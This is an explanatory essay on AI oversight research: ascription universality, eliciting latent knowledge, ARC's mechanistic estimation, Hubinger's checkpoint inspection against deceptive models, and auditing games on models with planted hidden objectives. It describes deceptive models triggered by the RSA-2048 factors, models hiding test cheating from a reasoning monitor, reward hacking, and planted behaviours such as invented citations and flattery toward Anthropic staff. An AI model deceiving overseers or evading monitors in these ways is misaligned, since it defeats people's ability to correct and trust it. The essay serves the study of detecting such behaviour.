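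For example, suppose a program has two halves, each with an independent 10% chance of containing a backdoor that anyone who reads that half will notice. The overseer reads the first half, finds nothing, and puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%. The agent reads the second half and finds one, so its estimate is 100%. An observer who learns both estimates will believe the agent. The left side is 1 and the right side is 0.1, so the overseer's beliefs don't dominate. If the overseer had read both halves, the observer would adopt the overseer's estimate whatever the agent believed. The full condition requires the observer to do the same for every other quantity.

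A suitable Φ is roughly one that someone could confirm by looking at finitely many of the beliefs. Christiano adds this restriction partly to avoid paradoxes about quantities that depend on the overseer's own answers.

Two programs can give the same answer and not be equally trustworthy. Suppose one program divides 113,327 by every number from 2 to 336, finds no divisor, and reports that 113,327 is prime. Another program reports that every number is prime. Both are right about 113,327, but an observer who knows how they work will trust only the first. So even on Christiano's view, the overseer needs to know enough about where a belief came from to tell whether the agent had good grounds for it.

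The condition also depends on who the observer is. A commenter pointed out that it fails if the observer has just thought of a random number, because the overseer doesn't know the number. Christiano agreed that the overseer must know every fact the observer knows. He would like a definition without this requirement, preferably one based on justified belief, but he noted that philosophers have long worked on justified belief without making enough progress for his purposes.

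Wei Dai asked what it would mean for an agent to trick an overseer like this. Christiano gave the example of an agent that designs a computer with a backdoor. If the backdoor would work, the overseer will know about it. The agent could still get lucky by relying on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true. So things can still go wrong when the condition holds, but the observer has no reason to expect the agent to outwit the overseer. Christiano thinks this is good enough, because people worry about AI when they have an argument that something bad will happen, and the condition would defeat that argument. But the reassurance depends on the observer's judgement, since an observer who overestimates the overseer could think the condition holds when it doesn't.

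### A different overseer for each agent

No single overseer can dominate every agent, because someone could always build an agent that knows more. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, with one overseer, A[C], for each computation C to be judged. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C.

He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. For example, he hopes that an HCH tree with a budget of kn steps could dominate one with a budget of n steps, for some fixed number k. If k is 3, overseeing a computation of a million steps takes three million steps. If the number of steps needed grew with the square of n instead, overseeing it would take a trillion.

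In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, so two equally complex agents get the same overseer. This overseer might be a long debate between perfect debaters. It gets no information about how either agent works or was made, and relies on the debaters to find the best arguments by themselves.

Real debaters aren't perfect, so in the practical version the overseer can also use C as a hint about what the agent knows. For a neural network, C includes the training run, through which the agent acquired its capabilities. The debaters could train alongside the network, share its parameters and internal values throughout, and refer to individual training examples. Or the people in an HCH tree could use interpretability tools, which analyse a network's internals, to connect its behaviour with its training data.

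Christiano doesn't think any of these practical overseers would be universal without additional techniques. He splits the problem into two questions: whether a procedure would be universal with perfect optimisation, and whether interpretability and parameter sharing could make up for imperfect optimisation. He expects a practical overseer to fail if its idealised counterpart does. He prefers to work on the first question because he wants to understand what universality requires without thinking about algorithmic difficulties.

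He also warns that if developers try out enough agents, they may find one that happens to fool the overseer. He proposes counting the whole selection process as part of C, so the overseer has to dominate the search as well as the agent it found.

### Learning that a method works

Christiano considers how an overseer could keep up with a program that searches for a good method of predicting past data and then applies that method to new questions. He looks at three kinds of method the search might find, and uses HCH as the overseer.

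Suppose the method is a set of rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". If HCH can see the training data, it can calculate how probable the data would be if the rules were true. If the rules explain the data well, then by Bayes' rule HCH should become more confident in them. It can then follow the same steps as the program and reach the same conclusions about Bob.

A physical model is harder. Suppose the program predicts what will happen in a room by simulating every atom, and the room contains Alice and Bob. HCH can gain confidence in the physics in the same way, but the physics describes only atoms, so HCH also needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, such as a guess about which atoms make up Alice's hand. It can test this guess against what it already knows about people. Christiano hopes that finding the bridging hypothesis won't be much harder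 than finding the physics, because a model that predicts what Alice does must already contain part of the connection between her and the atoms.

His third case is reasoning that would seem alien to people. To forecast whether the stock market will rise today, a program fills in a large matrix whose rows and columns each stand for an event. It imposes constraints and, among all the matrices that satisfy them, picks the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from a square matrix's entries. Then it reads its forecast from one entry.

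A tiny version shows what the program is doing. Let p be the chance that the market rises, q the chance of an interest rate cut, and r the chance of both:

| | Something known to be true | Market rises | Rate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something known to be true | 1 | p | q |
| Market rises | p | p | r |
| Rate cut | q | r | q |

The determinant is p(1 − p)q(1 − q) − (r − pq)². With no other information, it is largest when p and q are both 1/2 and r is 1/4, so the program treats the events as two independent coin flips. If the program learns that the market always rises after a rate cut, r must equal q, and the determinant becomes q(p − q)(1 − p). This is largest when q is 1/3 and p is 2/3, so the forecast for the market rises from 50% to 67%. This is sensible because three possibilities remain and the market rises in two of them.

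A person can see why the method works with three rows. There might still be an argument for it with thousands of rows, but Christiano doesn't think the overseer can count on having one. Finding the argument could be harder than finding the method, and a version people could understand might be far longer than the method. He also expects some good methods to have no clean argument for them.

Christiano therefore thinks the overseer has to infer from the method's success that it works, as with the Bayesian argument about Ramanujan's record. The overseer can learn fairly easily that the program makes good forecasts, but it is harder to decide what the other entries in the matrix mean and whether to believe them. He suggests that the overseer look for a way to match the rows with real events. A good match would explain both why the constraints agree with known facts and why the forecasts come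 true. An explanation that covers both is simpler than two unrelated ones, so a Bayesian would favour it and could then believe the entry for the rate cut. Christiano calls this discussion "pretty speculative", and he has no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning that applies to it.

### Could HCH keep up with Ramanujan?

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu tested the idea on a harder case. He tells how Ramanujan solved a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task is to find the house where the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When someone asked how he had done it, he said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and "the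 answer came to my mind".

Checking the answer is easy. If there are 288 houses, the house is number 204, and the numbers on each side add up to 20,706. Zhu agrees that explicit reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, and mathematicians have proved nearly all of his roughly 3,900 claims. But Zhu sees no reason to think that people who break questions into smaller questions could reproduce the intuition behind them. As far as he knows, no mathematician since has thought the way Ramanujan did. If an AI system proved theorems that way, HCH might not be able to learn what it knew.

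Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the system, working out how and why it worked from the finished program. He doubted that HCH could do this efficiently enough, since it might have to untangle a convoluted algorithm and develop new theories to explain it. For a theorem prover like Ramanujan, it might need a good theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The resources required could easily grow much faster than those needed to run the system, which would defeat Christiano's aim of an overseer only slightly more powerful than the agent.

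Dai also worried about what would happen if the overseer did understand everything the model does. Training the model with gradient descent would then in effect be writing a program by nudging it towards what the overseer wants, and there are faster ways to write a program that you fully understand. Dai therefore suspected that iterated amplification would either be a slow form of programming or have to work without complete understanding. Another commenter suggested that the overseer could reject any computation it can't understand within a fixed number of steps, but this would again mean giving up useful methods.

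In reply to a later version of the question, Christiano said the overseer needs to know which facts the model knows, which is less than fully understanding what the model does. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Suppose a regression predicts house prices from floor area. Christiano thinks it probably doesn't know anything its user doesn't, but running it is much easier than choosing the line by hand.

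This answers Dai's point about programming, because it shows that training can save a lot of work even when the overseer understands the result. It doesn't answer his point about the resources required. A straight line has only two numbers to inspect, while Ramanujan's intuition seems to have contained a great deal of knowledge that he couldn't put into words. HCH could accept many of his claims because similar claims had proved correct, but it couldn't learn from that alone what else his intuition contained.

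### The diamond and the camera

Christiano later turned to the more limited problem of getting a truthful answer from a model about something it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people rate the predicted videos. The system then carries out a sequence whose predicted video people rated highly. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one.

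To predict that video correctly, the model presumably has to contain information about the picture. The researchers want to add a "reporter" that reads the model's internal values and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without knowing how the theft would work. This requires far less than ascription universality, since the owner wants only clear answers to simple questions.

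Developers can train the reporter on cases where people know what happened, but at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" reports what the model knows. A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
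|---|---|---|---|
| A simple plan keeps the thief out | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a convincing picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

They differ only in the last row, and people can't correctly label a theft they can't detect. If people mislabel some training examples, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies their mistakes.

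Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by proposing training methods and trying to imagine a case in which each would fail. Suppose the person who operates the vault also supplies the labels. The camera's software has a hundred flaws, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 would miss this, so a reporter that simulates the observer would give the wrong answer and be penalized in training. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, would get it right. That reporter would still fail if the AI system later used a principle of physics that no human knows.

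AI assistants could help people learn that physics. But the model learned through gradient descent, while people learn through experiments and arguments, and we have no reason to expect both methods to produce the same knowledge with the same resources. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more resources. This is close to Dai's worry about reverse engineering, and here the difficulty comes from how the agent learned. Even if people could adopt the model's whole picture of the world, it might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

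The researchers also tried to make training prefer the direct translator by penalising some property of the human simulator. They considered penalising complicated reporters, but translating from a very large model could be more complicated than simulating a person. They also considered rewarding reporters that answer early in the model's computation. Suppose a thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief controls the camera, it is settled that people will think the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be stolen. A reporter rewarded for answering early would therefore say that the diamond is safe.

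These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues looked for a method that works even in the worst case, because they fear that a method that works for today's models could stop working soon after models surpass humans. They were most hopeful about limiting the reporter's computing time, since a direct translator can reuse work the model has already done. They expected significant progress by the end of 2022.

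### Explanations that no human can read

Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center, where the three researchers wrote that report. Much of the center's recent work is about estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic, and this work no longer requires a person to understand the model.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts with a second AI system that examines a model's outputs and flags catastrophic ones. The developers want to know how often the model will produce such an output, so they can train it to do so less often. They could run the model on random inputs and count the flagged outputs, but the failures that matter may be far too rare to measure that way.

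Suppose the detector flags an output only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the developers can tell from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing the combination would take about 10¹⁸. But if a single hidden cause triggered all three conditions together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than their estimate. An agent with a hidden objective might be such a cause, so the developers have to show from the model's structure that the conditions are independent.

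Real networks have far more complicated structure than this. The Alignment Research Center expects an explanation of a network to be a formal document that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would calculate the estimate from this document. If all went well, the human overseer could trust the estimate without understanding where it came from.

The researchers call such an estimate "mechanistic" if it comes from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones, though they say they can't define the word exactly. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are 1,048,576, and its known structure suggests an average output of 0. If someone tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time, ordinary sampling would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only about 0.0001, because the tests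 change it only for the hundred inputs tried. If the network in fact always outputs 1, the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong until someone explains why it does. But an agent can't mislead an overseer who uses this method just by behaving well in every test.

The centre's main conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is roughly that every network has a reasonably short explanation that would let a mechanistic method estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does, in about the same time. Sampling here means running the network 1/ε² times and averaging the outputs. The expected squared error is then ε² times the variance of the outputs, so 10,000 runs give ε = 0.01. For networks in general, the researchers aim only to match sampling, because some networks contain randomness that nobody can explain. They expect to do much better on trained networks, which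 have a lot of structure.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so the Alignment Research Center plans to build it while the network is learning. Its 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives the example of a model that learns that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. That fact would also go into the explanation, so the estimated risk of catastrophe would account for it even if no human knew it. This would meet much of Christiano's original requirement, with the algorithm rather than a person tracking what the agent knows.

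Christiano says in the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026) that if a chess program decided to lose on purpose, such an algorithm would give a lower probability that the program will win, but would never report that the program wasn't trying. Similarly, someone could ask how likely it is that an investigation of an agent's actions would find something horribly wrong, and the probability should jump when the agent starts trying to seize power. This wouldn't work if the agent could also make sure the investigation found nothing. Christiano thinks people could mostly solve this problem by asking about more thorough investigations, but that some philosophical work would remain.

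### Results so far

The clearest results are about networks with random parameters, which haven't learned anything. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network, from its parameters without running it. The method starts with statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and calculates what these become after each layer. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling both in theory and in practice.

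The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve on its methods for random networks. The contest uses networks with 32 layers of 256 units, and some entrants report that sampling is still more accurate at that size. The earlier result was for networks wider relative to their depth, so these reports don't contradict it, but it may not hold for networks of other shapes.

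Trained networks provide some evidence too. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the centre's earlier work, methods that looked inside models beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The team then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but no full solution, on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

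Christiano says the centre can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining a set of tiny test models, some with only a few hundred parameters, would be a huge milestone. To find out how often a large language model will solve simple mathematics problems, people have to run it and count the correct answers, because nobody can calculate the rate from its parameters.

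Other parts of the plan are less developed. The Alignment Research Center overview says that researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into a useful explanation. They have spent little time on real-world inputs and, recently, even less on what the model should be aligned to, which the overview calls the most neglected part of the agenda. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that explaining how a model works can't settle which of its actions are acceptable, because that depends on what people want and on the circumstances. Estimating more accurately how often an alarm will go off helps little if the alarm responds to the wrong things.

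Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist. He sees less than a 50% chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network, which is essentially the question Dai raised. Overall, he gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can do the research themselves. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance the centre will find out within six to twelve months.

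## Must oversight begin at the start of training?

The Alignment Research Center wants to build its explanation of a network while the network is learning. Evan Hubinger thinks overseers have to watch training because a finished agent may be working against them. In a discussion with Wei Dai in 2019, he wrote that an overseer will definitely need the history of how and why each part of a model arose to understand what the model is doing. In another discussion that year, he said that someone has already lost if they have to work out whether any model they are handed is deceptive.

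Hubinger calls a model deceptive if it behaves well in training so that it can pursue a hidden objective later. His essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) shows why testing such a model could fail, using an example from Christiano that resembles Cole's lecture. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number with two prime factors, and nobody knew the factors when Hubinger wrote. A deceptive model could behave well until its input contains them. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but a tester has to find them before they can be used in a test. If someone publishes the factors years later, the model may encounter them after deployment and stop behaving well.

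Looking inside the model might not show whether it is deceptive either. An inspector might find that the model contains an accurate prediction of what its overseer would consider acceptable. A well-behaved model could use this prediction to stay within the rules, but a deceptive one could use it to work out when it can break them unnoticed. Hubinger thinks the model's history would be particularly helpful in this case, because the overseer could see how training produced the prediction and what the model used it for during training.

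His remedy is to stop models from becoming deceptive in the first place. If training changes a model gradually, the model should become unacceptable in some noticeable way before it is able to deceive anyone. One possible early sign is the loss of what he calls myopia. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what HCH would say, and ignores the consequences. A model has to start choosing outputs for their consequences before it can deceive an overseer for later gain, so an overseer who catches that change in time doesn't need to detect deception.

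In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger says that checks on a finished model could plausibly catch one that has merely learned the wrong goal, but are unlikely to catch one that is trying to fool them. He therefore wants developers to build the checks into training.

One participant in the 2019 discussion thought Hubinger was probably wrong that oversight must fail if it starts late, unless the agent is much smarter than the overseer. Developers could train an overseer to detect deception, much as some image generators learn alongside a second network that tries to tell their pictures from real ones. This participant agreed that monitoring the whole path of training would make the safety guarantee much stronger. The comparison with images is imperfect because the second network learns from pictures that developers can correctly label as real or generated,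 while nobody can correctly label models whose deception has succeeded. Researchers have since tested Hubinger's claim more directly by auditing finished models in which other researchers had planted hidden objectives.

### Inspecting the checkpoints

Hubinger's scheme builds on iterated amplification. Let Mᵢ be the checkpoint that developers save after training step i, and let Amp(Mᵢ) be a person who can consult copies of Mᵢ. Suppose the developers trust Mᵢ, and that training needs at least r more steps to produce a model that can deceive Amp(Mᵢ). They train for r − 1 steps and then have Amp(Mᵢ) inspect the new checkpoints, none of which can deceive it yet. If Amp(Mᵢ) finds a fault, the developers return to the last good checkpoint and change the training. Otherwise, the newest checkpoint helps oversee the next stretch of training.

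The essay defines r as the number of steps before a model can convince the overseer that it is acceptable when it isn't. In his comments, Hubinger described r more loosely as the number of steps an attack takes to develop. Under the essay's definition, a fault may appear after a single step, as long as the model becomes able to hide it only much later.

Dai was puzzled that a larger r, which gives the overseer more time, also seemed to give it more checkpoints to inspect. Hubinger replied that the overseer could use binary search. Suppose r is 1,025, so there are 1,024 new checkpoints, and a fault first appears in number 700. The overseer inspects number 1,024 and finds the fault, then inspects number 512 and finds none, so the fault must have appeared between the two. Each further inspection halves the remaining range. After ten inspections in addition to the first, the overseer knows that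 the fault first appeared in number 700, and the developers restart from number 699. When nothing is wrong, one inspection per stretch is enough, so a run of a million steps takes 977 inspections.

Binary search works only if a fault stays visible once it has appeared. Using it weakens the claim that the overseer needs the history of every component. An overseer who looks at 11 checkpoints out of 1,024 confirms that training started from an acceptable model and that no long stretch went unchecked, which requires much less understanding than following how the model learned.

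The developers also need to know r, but Hubinger gives no way to measure it. If they assume r is 1,025 when it is really 600, checkpoint 1,024 may already be able to pass the inspection dishonestly, and that checkpoint would then help inspect its successors. Hubinger warns in his 2020 overview that even an overseer stronger than the model might fail to detect its deception, if deception is easier to hide than to find. A model can also become stronger than the overseer it learned to imitate by finding a more compact way to do the same work.

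Restarting training wastes computation and risks accepting a faulty run that the inspection missed. Suppose an inspection catches 90% of faulty runs and never rejects a good one. If 10% of runs are faulty, a run that passes has about a 1% chance of being faulty. If 90% are faulty, the chance rises to about 47%, because missed faults are then almost as common as good runs. Developers who keep restarting until a run passes therefore need to find out why the earlier runs failed.

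A checkpoint might also pass inspection without any deception and still be dangerous. Hubinger describes a model that isn't deceptive now but would become so if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. To rule this out, the overseer has to judge how the model would behave in circumstances it has never encountered, which is much of what makes a finished model hard to judge.

### Wei Dai's objections

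Dai asked what "look for any attacks" would involve, how many copies of the model the overseer would consult, and how the overseer could catch every kind of attack without constantly rejecting good models. Hubinger said this was the hard part and still a very open problem. He hoped that an overseer that knew everything the model knew would be safe from attacks that exploit the overseer's ignorance. Dai answered that ruling out one class of attack doesn't help much unless someone can list all the others.

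Hubinger's essay suggests avoiding the list by having the overseer start out unsure about every model and approve only those transparent enough that it would have noticed a problem. The overseer can then reject a model without proving that it is bad, but it needs proof that a model is good before approving it. Hubinger considers this the most demanding condition. If no competitive model is that transparent, the overseer will reject them all.

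Another objection concerns faults that the agent never planned. Suppose an overseer slightly overrates reports that contain a certain reassuring phrase. Training tries many variations and reinforces the ones that score well, so the agent ends up using the phrase constantly. The agent has never considered how to fool anyone, so an overseer who searches its reasoning for such a plan will find nothing. Dai pointed out that even quite unintelligent training can find every flaw of this kind, given enough computing power.

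Hubinger replied that the change would be slow and continuous, so an overseer who inspects checkpoints should be able to catch it. This is plausible if the overseer compares the reports over time and asks why the phrase is spreading. But the flaw that makes the overseer overrate the phrase could also make it approve of checkpoints that use the phrase more often.

An experiment at OpenAI gives Dai's concern some support. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues had one language model monitor the written reasoning of another, which was learning to program through reinforcement learning. To discourage cheating on the tests, they penalised the second model for reasoning openly about it, but over time the penalty mainly taught the model to cheat without mentioning it, so that the monitor accepted its reasoning.

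In one version of Hubinger's proposal, the overseer's verdict is part of the loss, so every update pushes the model towards being acceptable to the overseer. He considered using the verdict only to pass or fail the model, which might make training less likely to produce a model that games it. He decided against this, partly because transparency may be so hard to achieve that the model has to be trained for it directly. Another reason he gives for inspecting the entire run is that a model might influence its own training.

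Dai and Hubinger eventually realised they had different training methods in mind. Hubinger assumed that the model learns by imitating its overseer, and that the inspection is a separate signal. Dai had in mind Christiano's plan to use reinforcement learning, which trains the model to maximise the overseer's rating of each answer, so it can exploit any flaw in the ratings. Hubinger said he was more sceptical than Christiano about moving away from imitation. Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so current practice is closer to the case that worried Dai.

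Dai and Hubinger never agreed on whether training will stay gradual. Dai noted that people sometimes improve things in leaps and argued that an algorithm could too. He imagined gradient descent with an added component that recognises where training is heading and jumps there. Hubinger said such a method would surprise him.

### Models that are too simple to inspect

Peter Barnett argues in *Doing oversight from the very start of training seems hard* that it isn't practical to begin oversight at the first training step, though that would seem the safest time if prevention is better than detection. A new network's parameters are random, so an interpretability tool has no structure to find. Its outputs are random too, so tests of its behaviour are meaningless. The network also can't help a person inspect anything, because it can't yet write a sentence and hasn't learned what people find acceptable.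 Barnett concludes that developers will have to do some training before oversight can start, and must make sure this training doesn't produce a capable model with the wrong aims.

A random network can't deceive anyone either. The schedule works if overseers can inspect a model before it can deceive them, but nobody has shown which comes first. One reader suggested that an overseer could accept an early network as harmless if it looks random, since so little training couldn't have produced an attack sophisticated enough to look random. Another said that developers can use an older or smaller model as the overseer, and that capabilities grow smoothly enough with size and training to make this fairly easy. Developers usually have an older model, so this answers Barnett's point about the lack of help. But it doesn't make a random network easier to read, and someone still needs a reason to trust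 the older model.

*Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* places the dangerous period after pretraining, when developers train a language model to be an assistant. During pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and it learns to portray liars because people often lie in that text. But gradient descent adjusts everything that affects the next word, so a concealed aim that doesn't improve the predictions should fade. Reinforcement learning gives much sparser feedback. If human raters slightly prefer flattery, for example, it could reward a policy of merely pretending to be honest, and it could quickly assemble that policy from skills the model already has.

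The essay proposes to take advantage of this. Before the second phase, researchers prompt the model to write both honest and deceitful text, and record which parts of the network are active only for the deceitful text. They then save checkpoints at unpredictable times as the model becomes an assistant. Activity in those parts should decline, except when someone asks the model to play a liar or discuss lying. If it rises instead, the developers should abandon the run, reconsider the rewards, and restart the second phase. They should not edit the model to reduce the measured activity, because this could teach it a form of deceit that the tools don't detect. A model could in principle develop deceit from scratch in other parts of the network, but the essay predicts that this would be slower and clumsier, and so easier to notice.

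This proposal needs much less history than Hubinger's, but it is untested and depends on researchers being able to distinguish the parts of the model that produce deceit from those that merely represent it. It also assumes that pretraining leaves nothing worse than a knowledge of lying. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested how the pretraining text affects a model's later behaviour. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misaligned AI increased them. The effects weakened but persisted after the models were trained as assistants. A developer who begins oversight only after pretraining should therefore at least know what text the model was pretrained on.

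### Do abilities appear gradually?

Each of these schemes relies on detecting a problem before it has fully developed, but some abilities appear quite abruptly. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads, small mechanisms that let a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the same text. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". In models with more than one layer, these heads formed in a short period early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text.

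The usual explanation is that an induction head needs several parts. One part records which word came before each word, and another uses this record to find the earlier match. Neither is much use alone, so performance jumps when both are in place. The jump is abrupt only in relative terms, though. If each update uses a million tokens, that period contains 2,500 updates, and an overseer who inspected the model every thousand updates would see the change under way.

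Grokking is more troubling, because the change can be well advanced before it shows in behaviour. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that small networks could learn their training examples perfectly within about a thousand steps but keep failing on new examples until almost a million steps, when they learned to solve those too.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens in between for a network that adds numbers modulo 113, which means that the count returns to 0 after 112. The finished network represents each number as an angle and adds by rotating. Once the researchers knew this, they could measure how much of the rotation method was present at each saved checkpoint. The network memorised its examples in roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data. It built the rotation method gradually until about pass 9,400, while its performance on new sums stayed poor.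 Performance improved sharply only when the network discarded the memorised answers, over the next 4,600 passes.

So the ability formed gradually, as Hubinger's scheme requires, but the researchers found their measure by taking apart the finished network. An overseer watching for an unfamiliar kind of fault would have no finished example to study. The network was also tiny, and its task had an exact mathematical description.

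Some sudden changes come from the way people keep score. Researchers led by Jason Wei argued in 2022 that large language models have emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear unpredictably in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps disappear with a different measure. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and the model must get all of them right to score a point:

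| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who looks only at the second column sees almost nothing until the model is quite good at the task. The same arithmetic applies to the checkpoints of one model. An overseer should therefore measure partial success at anything dangerous, such as single steps of a deception, rather than wait for a complete one. But this arithmetic doesn't explain every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at the level of guessing until a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even with a smoother measure.

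Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared reasoning models with the pretrained models they were built from. The reasoning models did better with one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models matched or overtook them when both had many attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable. If so, an overseer could check for a dangerous ability before reinforcement learning begins by sampling the pretrained model many times. However, Yiyou Sun and colleagues found programming problems that a model initially failed to solve even with the most attempts they tried. With a suitable training recipe, its reward stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly to a nearly perfect level.

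A field called developmental interpretability tries to detect such changes without knowing in advance what a network will learn. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used the local learning coefficient, which roughly measures how precisely the parameters have to be set to keep the loss low, to divide the training of small transformers into stages. Some of these stages were hard to see in the loss itself. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), George Wang and colleagues tracked how parts of a small network responded to different kinds of text, and found a mechanism for counting spaces that nobody had been looking for. These methods could help with Dai's question about what to look for, but a stage boundary shows only that something changed, and an overseer still has to find out whether the change was harmful.

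Few researchers have followed misalignment itself as it develops. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues did so in 2025 while fine-tuning models on harmful advice. In one version of the experiment, training could adjust only a very small addition to the network. That addition changed direction within a short stretch of training, and the misaligned behaviour emerged around the same time. In Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking, misalignment scores also rose sharply just as the models learned to cheat. Developers could have noticed the cheating without looking inside the network, but by then the other misbehaviour had already begun.

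## What can partial knowledge of the training achieve?

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a finished language model with a hidden objective and asked them to find anything worrying about the model. The teams knew neither the objective nor how the model had acquired it. Hubinger, who worked on the experiment, had written in 2019 that someone who has to judge a finished model for deception has already lost.

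The hidden objective was to give answers that reward models would score highly. Developers train these networks to predict human ratings, then use them to score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents claiming that reward models have various biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. Afterwards it also exploited biases it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim.

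Three of the teams had the model's parameters and its training data, and all three found the objective within the three days allowed. Their methods included interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it didn't find the objective. Someone who sees chocolate turn up in a soup recipe can report an odd habit, but a document about reward models' preference for chocolate explains that habit and dozens of others.

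Four teams and one model can't establish a general rule, though. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, the team without access had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The other three teams had both the parameters and the data, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped. The same people can't play again, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is almost impossible. This model was also unusually easy in one respect, since its training data spelled out the biases it was trying to exploit.

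### AI agents as auditors

Anthropic gave an AI agent chat, interpretability and data-search tools and had it repeatedly investigate the model from the original game. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and tended to get stuck on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability and searching the training data by meaning mattered most for winning, which fits the human teams' results. But Anthropic had used this model while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

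*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of models. Each of its 56 models was given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had supposedly behaved that way. Each model was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods, one of which was more effective than the other. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and an attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

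| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Many varied situations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied questions, with the first words of the model's answer already supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
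| A change to the model's internal values meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a second model wrote the prompts. When the agent had to write them itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat, mostly because the agent used them too little or badly.

One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. An auditing agent using ordinary chat rarely discovered this, because it had no reason to claim that it worked for Anthropic. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users from Anthropic, because its training had featured such users. The agent followed up on this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models trained less strongly not to confess. An auditor can therefore sometimes learn something useful from the finished model about how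 it acquired a behaviour.

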